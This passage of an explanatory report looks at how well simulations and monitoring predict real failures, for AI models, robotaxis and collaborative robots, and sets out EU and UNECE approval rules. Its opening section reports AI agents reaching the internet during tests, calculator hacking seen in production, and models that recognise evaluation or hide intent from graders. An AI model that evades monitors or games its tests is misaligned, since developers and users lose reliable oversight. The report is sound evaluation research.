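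Anthropic says that checking every route to the internet before the tests and watching the logs during them could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. However, blocking internet access makes the agent's setting less realistic and may make the test easier for it to recognise.

### What monitoring adds

Production monitoring doesn't require simulated users or tools. It measured the real rate of calculator hacking, whereas the replay estimate was off by a factor of 21. A monitor that recognised every case would detect about 35 in 100,000 conversations. However, users would already have received the misleading answers by then, a drawback that robotaxi records share.

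Monitoring in production also has limits. Williams and colleagues used the same automated graders for the forecasts and for production, so if the graders overlooked a kind of misbehaviour, it would be missing from both and the forecast would look accurate. To detect some deceptive behaviour, the graders rely on the model revealing its intent in its written reasoning, which future models may not do. Rates of misbehaviour also typically varied more within a single release than between releases, so a developer who compares only two weeks could mistake ordinary variation for the effect of a new model. A model in production may also be aware of being watched, since the reasoning about oversight that Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied can occur there too.

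Incidents in a record can also go unnoticed until somebody reads it. The earliest of Anthropic's incidents dated from April, but the company did not find the incidents until late July, a day after it began its review. The two affected organisations it had managed to contact had not noticed anything.

Outsiders have less access to these records than to those of robotaxis, whose operators must at least report crashes to a regulator. OpenAI acknowledges that real conversations are private, so outside evaluators generally can't see them and the best evidence is often available only to the company that built the model. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that evaluation awareness is a reason to let outside evaluators examine more than a model's answers. Anthropic said in July that it was discussing such a review of its incidents with the independent evaluator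 METR, which would see all the transcripts and be able to run the models involved.

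## How engineers and regulators judge simulated evidence

Few developers have enough paired tests or production data to calculate how far they can trust a simulator. They still have to decide when to stop testing, and a regulator may have to decide whether to accept the result.

### When practitioners stop testing

In interviews for a July 2026 study by Song and colleagues, nine practitioners described how they make that decision for automated vehicles. They work for nine companies in six countries, and the researchers recruited seven of them by convenience sampling from their own contacts.

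The practitioners judge a simulator's fidelity by the purpose of the test. They also reported that simulated evidence doesn't always transfer to the vehicle, partly because the simulated surroundings are unrealistic. One engineer explained that a neural network can also behave differently after developers convert and compress it for the vehicle's smaller computer. Tests of the original network could miss these differences even if the simulator reproduced the road perfectly. The practitioners' remedy is to repeat the simulated tests with the converted network.

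None of them reported a general rule for when testing is sufficient. One compares the results with requirements the team set before testing. Two use measures of performance and coverage, two rely partly on experience when the boundary is unclear, and two said that time and resources affect how much they test. One who uses safety cases still struggles to define "safe enough".

Two practitioners also check whether the vehicle keeps behaving as expected as it accumulates miles. This is a reasonable way to find frequent faults but not rare ones, as the road-testing calculations showed.

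Nine interviews can establish that a problem exists but not how common it is. Even if the nine were a random sample, up to 28% of practitioners could have a general rule without any of the nine reporting one. Song and colleagues also relied on what the interviewees told them and did not watch any tests or inspect the results.

### What robotics developers report

For *A Study on the Challenges of Using Robotics Simulators for Testing* (2020), Afzal, Katz and colleagues surveyed developers who work with robots, though not specifically collaborative ones. They advertised an online questionnaire in November 2019 on robotics forums, social media and university mailing lists. Of the 151 people who started it, 82 finished.

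About 85% of the 82 respondents had used simulation for testing, its most common use. In their most recent project with a simulator, 62% had used it daily. But 28 respondents had decided against simulation for at least one project. Fifteen of them said it was not realistic or accurate enough, and fifteen said they lacked time or resources. Respondents could give more than one reason.

One complaint was about a vehicle model whose developer had left out the tyres, so its cornering was unrealistic at higher speeds. Another developer wanted identical starting conditions to produce identical results. Others were more forgiving, and one wrote that "not everything can be tested, but a lot can be".

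The survey doesn't show what share of all robotics developers use simulators, because everyone who finished it had used one, and a questionnaire about simulators probably appeals most to people who use them. Afzal and colleagues wrote that field testing was still the main way to verify robots, citing two earlier studies. That is hard to reconcile with Adigun and colleagues' statement that measurements of collaborative AI systems usually rely on simulators, unless collaborative systems differ from other robots in this respect. The 85% figure doesn't resolve this conflict, because a developer can use a simulator every day and still base the final decision on physical tests.

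Such a survey also can't establish how large the reality gap is, because each developer judged a different robot, task and simulator, and gave an opinion rather than a paired measurement of simulation and reality. These opinions are also likely to miss false confidence, the more dangerous kind of error. A developer can see an absurd movement on the screen, but learns that the simulator missed a failure only when that failure happens in reality. If a simulator can't show a failure that occurs once in 10,000 hours, a developer who runs the real robot for 500 hours has a 95% chance of never seeing it, and may then report that the simulator is accurate.

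The survey is better evidence about why people don't use simulators. More realistic physics would not help a team that has no time to build the simulated workplace.

### How a regulator assesses a simulator

In the European Union, a manufacturer that wants approval for a driverless vehicle can submit simulated evidence, but it must show that the simulator is credible. The procedure is in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022).

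The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) hosts the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, where governments agree on common vehicle rules. In November 2024, the forum endorsed guidelines on safety requirements and test methods for automated driving, according to *ADS*, a page on the regulation-tracking website GlobalAutoRegs. UNECE's approach combines simulated, track and road tests. A separate UN regulation on driver assistance, published on EUR-Lex, has an annex on simulator credibility with almost the same title as the EU's.

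Under the EU procedure, the manufacturer describes what the simulator will test, which simplifications it contains, how accurate it needs to be, and why the remaining difference from reality is acceptable for that test. Models need anything from no assessment to a full one, depending on how badly an error could hurt someone and how much the simulated results influence the driving system.

For management, the manufacturer must store every version of the simulator that produced evidence for approval and be able to trace each result to its version. It must also document the data used to calibrate and validate the models, and explain why it considers the teams that validate and use the models competent.

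Verification means checking that the program correctly computes the model its designers intended. The manufacturer looks for coding mistakes and estimates numerical errors, such as those caused by long time steps. It also performs a sensitivity analysis, changing the inputs slightly to see which affect the result most.

To validate a simulator, the manufacturer compares it with reality. The manufacturer chooses what to compare, such as the share of objects detected or the moment when braking begins, and sets a threshold for acceptable agreement. The regulation gives no numerical threshold. It also lets the manufacturer validate the sensors, the vehicle, the whole system, or any combination of these, although parts that match reality separately may not match it when combined.

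The last step is to estimate how wrong the simulated result could be because of uncertainty in the model's inputs, parameters and structure. The manufacturer must try to separate random variation from uncertainty that more data could reduce. If the total uncertainty is large, the manufacturer must add safety margins. The assessment ends by defining the range of conditions in which the simulator may support approval.

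For validation, the manufacturer must choose enough scenarios to ensure that the simulator performs the same way in others. This requirement seems impossible to meet in full, because agreement in some scenarios doesn't guarantee agreement in others, as Fremont and colleagues' one case of false confidence illustrates.

### What simulation cannot replace

The EU accepts simulation particularly for situations that are difficult to stage on a track or road. But approval can't rest on simulation alone, and the approval authority must conduct or witness a set of physical tests. On the track, for example, the vehicle must avoid a pedestrian dummy that crosses its lane at 5 kilometres per hour. On the road, it must handle roadworks marked by cones and respond to traffic lights or to an officer who orders it to stop. The authority leaves out tests for situations the vehicle is not designed to handle.

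The road tests cover the same situations as the faults behind Waymo's recalls of November 2026 and its ban from California's freeways, but they would not necessarily have revealed those faults. Waymo's car obeyed the police officer's hand signal at first, so it could have passed a simple version of the test. The regulation also sets no number of repetitions, so passing can show that the vehicle has a required ability, but not that it fails rarely enough. At 95% confidence, the failure rate could still be as high as 95% after one successful run and 14% after 20.

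After approval, the manufacturer must also supply production evidence. It must notify the authorities without delay of any collision that deploys an airbag, causes damage above a threshold or injures someone who needs medical assistance. Every year it must also report a wider range of events per hour of operation or per kilometre, and show that they are consistent with the safety it claimed before approval. These reports include hours or distance driven, which injury registers lack. The manufacturer does not have to count each driving situation separately, so it could report its fleet's total distance without revealing how many closed lanes the vehicles encountered.

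The EU has so far also limited exposure by capping registrations of each type of driverless vehicle at 1,500 a year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) prepares for unlimited numbers of vehicles that park themselves at up to 30 kilometres per hour. It adds physical tests for parking but leaves the credibility rules unchanged.

Those credibility rules contain no separate requirements for learned components. The manufacturer has to validate a simulated camera the same way whether a neural network or a fixed program reads the images. The manufacturer doesn't have to check whether the network relies on the same parts of a real image and a synthetic one, the problem Safaei and colleagues studied. In Song and colleagues' study, two practitioners said that established safety arguments are harder to apply to complex AI systems, and none reported a generally effective solution.

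### The UN regulation in December 2026

Draft UN Regulation No. 185, on automated driving, was not in force in December 2026 but will probably enter into force at the end of January 2027. The World Forum adopted it on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). On 30 July the United Nations (2026) notified the parties to the underlying agreement, giving them six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation will enter into force for those that have not opted out.

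The new regulation places less weight on fixed tests than on the manufacturer's safety case, its internal safety processes and monitoring after release, according to Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group (session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). A parallel set of global rules calls for simulated, track and road tests (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*, 2026). The UNECE is also preparing guidance on the regulation and the global rules. The guidance covers simulator credibility but, according to GlobalAutoRegs, adds no new obligations. A UNECE working party was still reviewing a revised draft in September.

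### Different rules for robots

Collaborative robots come under machinery law and robot standards. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, incorporated the rules for collaborative robots from ISO/TS 15066. Where a robot's arm may touch a person, engineers usually check it by physical measurement. They put a force sensor where the arm could strike someone, using a spring and a pad to imitate the relevant part of the body, and compare the readings with the permitted limits.

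Simulated searches like those of Huck and colleagues can help the engineer choose where to measure force, and the sensor's readings then replace the simulation's rough estimates. But the sensor measures only how hard the arm strikes, not whether a neural network would have detected the person first.

The EU Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. *The need for systematic approaches in risk assessment of safety-critical AI-applications* (Wolny, Vock and colleagues, 2025) explains that the regulation sets general safety objectives and leaves the technical details to standards. The regulation doesn't use the term "artificial intelligence". Its explicit provisions on machine learning cover systems with "self-evolving behaviour", which Wolny and colleagues interpret as systems that continue to learn after they go on sale or into use. A network that developers train beforehand and then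 freeze falls outside that definition.

This distinction doesn't match the risks in the sorting cell very well. The network that sorts objects keeps learning from the operator, while the one that detects the operator's hands might be frozen. The hand-detecting network controls whether the arm brakes, so an error in it could be more dangerous.

The regulation may still cover the frozen network, because it separately lists protective devices that detect people. According to Wolny and colleagues, such a device may need an assessment by an outside body if it has no harmonised standard, which is a standard manufacturers can follow to be presumed compliant with the law. Under the EU's AI Act, as they described it in 2025, a safety component that needs an outside assessment counts as high-risk and has to meet stricter requirements. Whether a hand detector counts as high-risk could therefore depend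 on whether a harmonised standard for it exists yet.

Wolny and colleagues do not describe any equivalent in machinery law of the credibility assessment for vehicle simulators. They report that machinery manufacturers rarely write safety cases, and that nobody had yet published a detailed one for AI in machinery. The safety case that Adigun and colleagues propose for the sorting cell would therefore go beyond normal practice. Wolny and colleagues favour wider use of safety cases but acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence of their value.

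### One claim about the robot cell

The sorting cell's engineers could still follow the vehicle procedure voluntarily. Suppose they want to use simulation to support the claim that the arm stops before contact in dim light. The table applies each step of the procedure to that claim and lists the evidence that would still be missing.

| Step | What the engineers could do | What would still be missing |
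|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Limit the claim to light of 50 to 100 lux, an arm speed of 0.5 metres per second and hands approaching at up to 1.6 metres per second | How often the light falls below 50 lux and how often workers reach faster |
| Management | Store the versions of the simulator and the hand-detection network behind each result | Evidence about the network after retraining |
| Verification | Halve the simulator's time step and check that the smallest gap hardly changes | Evidence that the model matches the real cell |
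| Validation | Repeat simulated reaches in the real cell with a dummy hand, and compare when the arm starts to brake | Results for other gloves and sleeves, and the reactions of real workers |
| Uncertainty | Vary the delays and the braking distance over their measured ranges, and enlarge the safety zone accordingly | The effect of anything the model leaves out, such as a flickering lamp or a dirty lens |

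The sensitivity analysis is simple here because a formula gives the protective separation distance. Adding 10 milliseconds to the reaction time adds 2.1 centimetres to the distance, since both the person and the arm keep moving, while adding the same amount to the stopping time adds 1.6 centimetres. Engineers also need to remeasure the reaction time, because a camera may use a longer exposure in dim light and deliver its images later.

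Suppose the engineers know the reaction time to within 0.03 seconds, the stopping time to within 0.02 seconds and the braking distance to within 1 centimetre. If all three errors go the wrong way, the extra distance is

$$(1.6+0.5)\times 0.03 + 1.6\times 0.02 + 0.01 \approx 0.105 \text{ metres}.$$

That would use up the whole 10-centimetre margin in the earlier example. The engineers already need that margin for other errors, so they would have to enlarge the zone from 0.87 to about 0.98 metres.

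This calculation assumes that the network detects the hand. To examine what happens when something fails, the guidance from the University of York suggests injecting the fault into the simulation without modelling its cause. The engineers could make the simulated network miss the hand in one or more consecutive images. At ten images a second, the person and the arm come 21 centimetres closer with each miss, so enlarging the zone by another 42 centimetres would allow for two misses in a row.

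The engineers would then need to know how often the real network misses three images in a row. They can count that with the real camera and real hands while the arm is switched off, so they don't need realistic simulated images of hands in the dark, but the count takes many reaches. If they make 60 reaches, 12 at each of five light levels, and the network never misses three images in a row, the failure rate at any one level could still be as high as 22%.

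The York guidance also recommends monitoring for conditions outside the tested range. In the cell, a light meter could stop the arm below 50 lux. The engineers could check this stop more easily than a network's performance in near darkness, and they would no longer need to simulate darker conditions to support the claim.

Adigun and colleagues' illuminance threshold of 100 would not pass this assessment because the published evidence includes no comparison with the real cell.

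### Checking documents or checking predictions

A manufacturer could complete every step of the EU procedure and still have a simulator that predicts badly. The authority must assess the manufacturer's documents but can choose whether to run physical tests of the complete simulator. The manufacturer chooses the validation scenarios, the measures and the thresholds, and may reuse results from earlier assessments.

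The choice of measure can hide a dangerous error, as an average did for the models of workers. If the real arm brakes a second later than the simulator predicted in five of 100 runs and exactly as predicted in the rest, the average error is only 0.05 seconds. But in those five runs, the person and the arm could come 2.1 metres closer than predicted.

The European Commission relies on documents because, it says, automated driving systems are too complex to assess through performance requirements and tests alone. The regulation also notes that driving systems and simulators differ widely, so the assessment has to be general enough to suit them all. These are good reasons for requiring documents. An engineer who reads that the camera model has no delay can spot an error that a few track tests might miss, and no practical number of physical tests could cover every condition in which the manufacturer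 wants to use the simulator.

The documents must also include comparisons with physical tests, so the procedure checks some predictions. Its weakness is that the manufacturer can choose which predictions to check, and may already know the real results when it adjusts the simulator. Neither of the Commission's reasons requires the procedure to allow this.

Authorities could reduce this weakness without adding physical tests. They already choose the combinations of speed, position and other conditions for the mandatory tests, so they could ask the manufacturer to submit predictions for those combinations beforehand, from a version of the simulator it is no longer allowed to change. Comparing these predictions with the test results would expose a poor simulator. But even if 30 randomly chosen predictions all proved correct, up to about 10% of the simulator's predictions for similar tests could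 still be wrong, so the authority would still depend on the documents and, after approval, the yearly reports to catch rarer errors.
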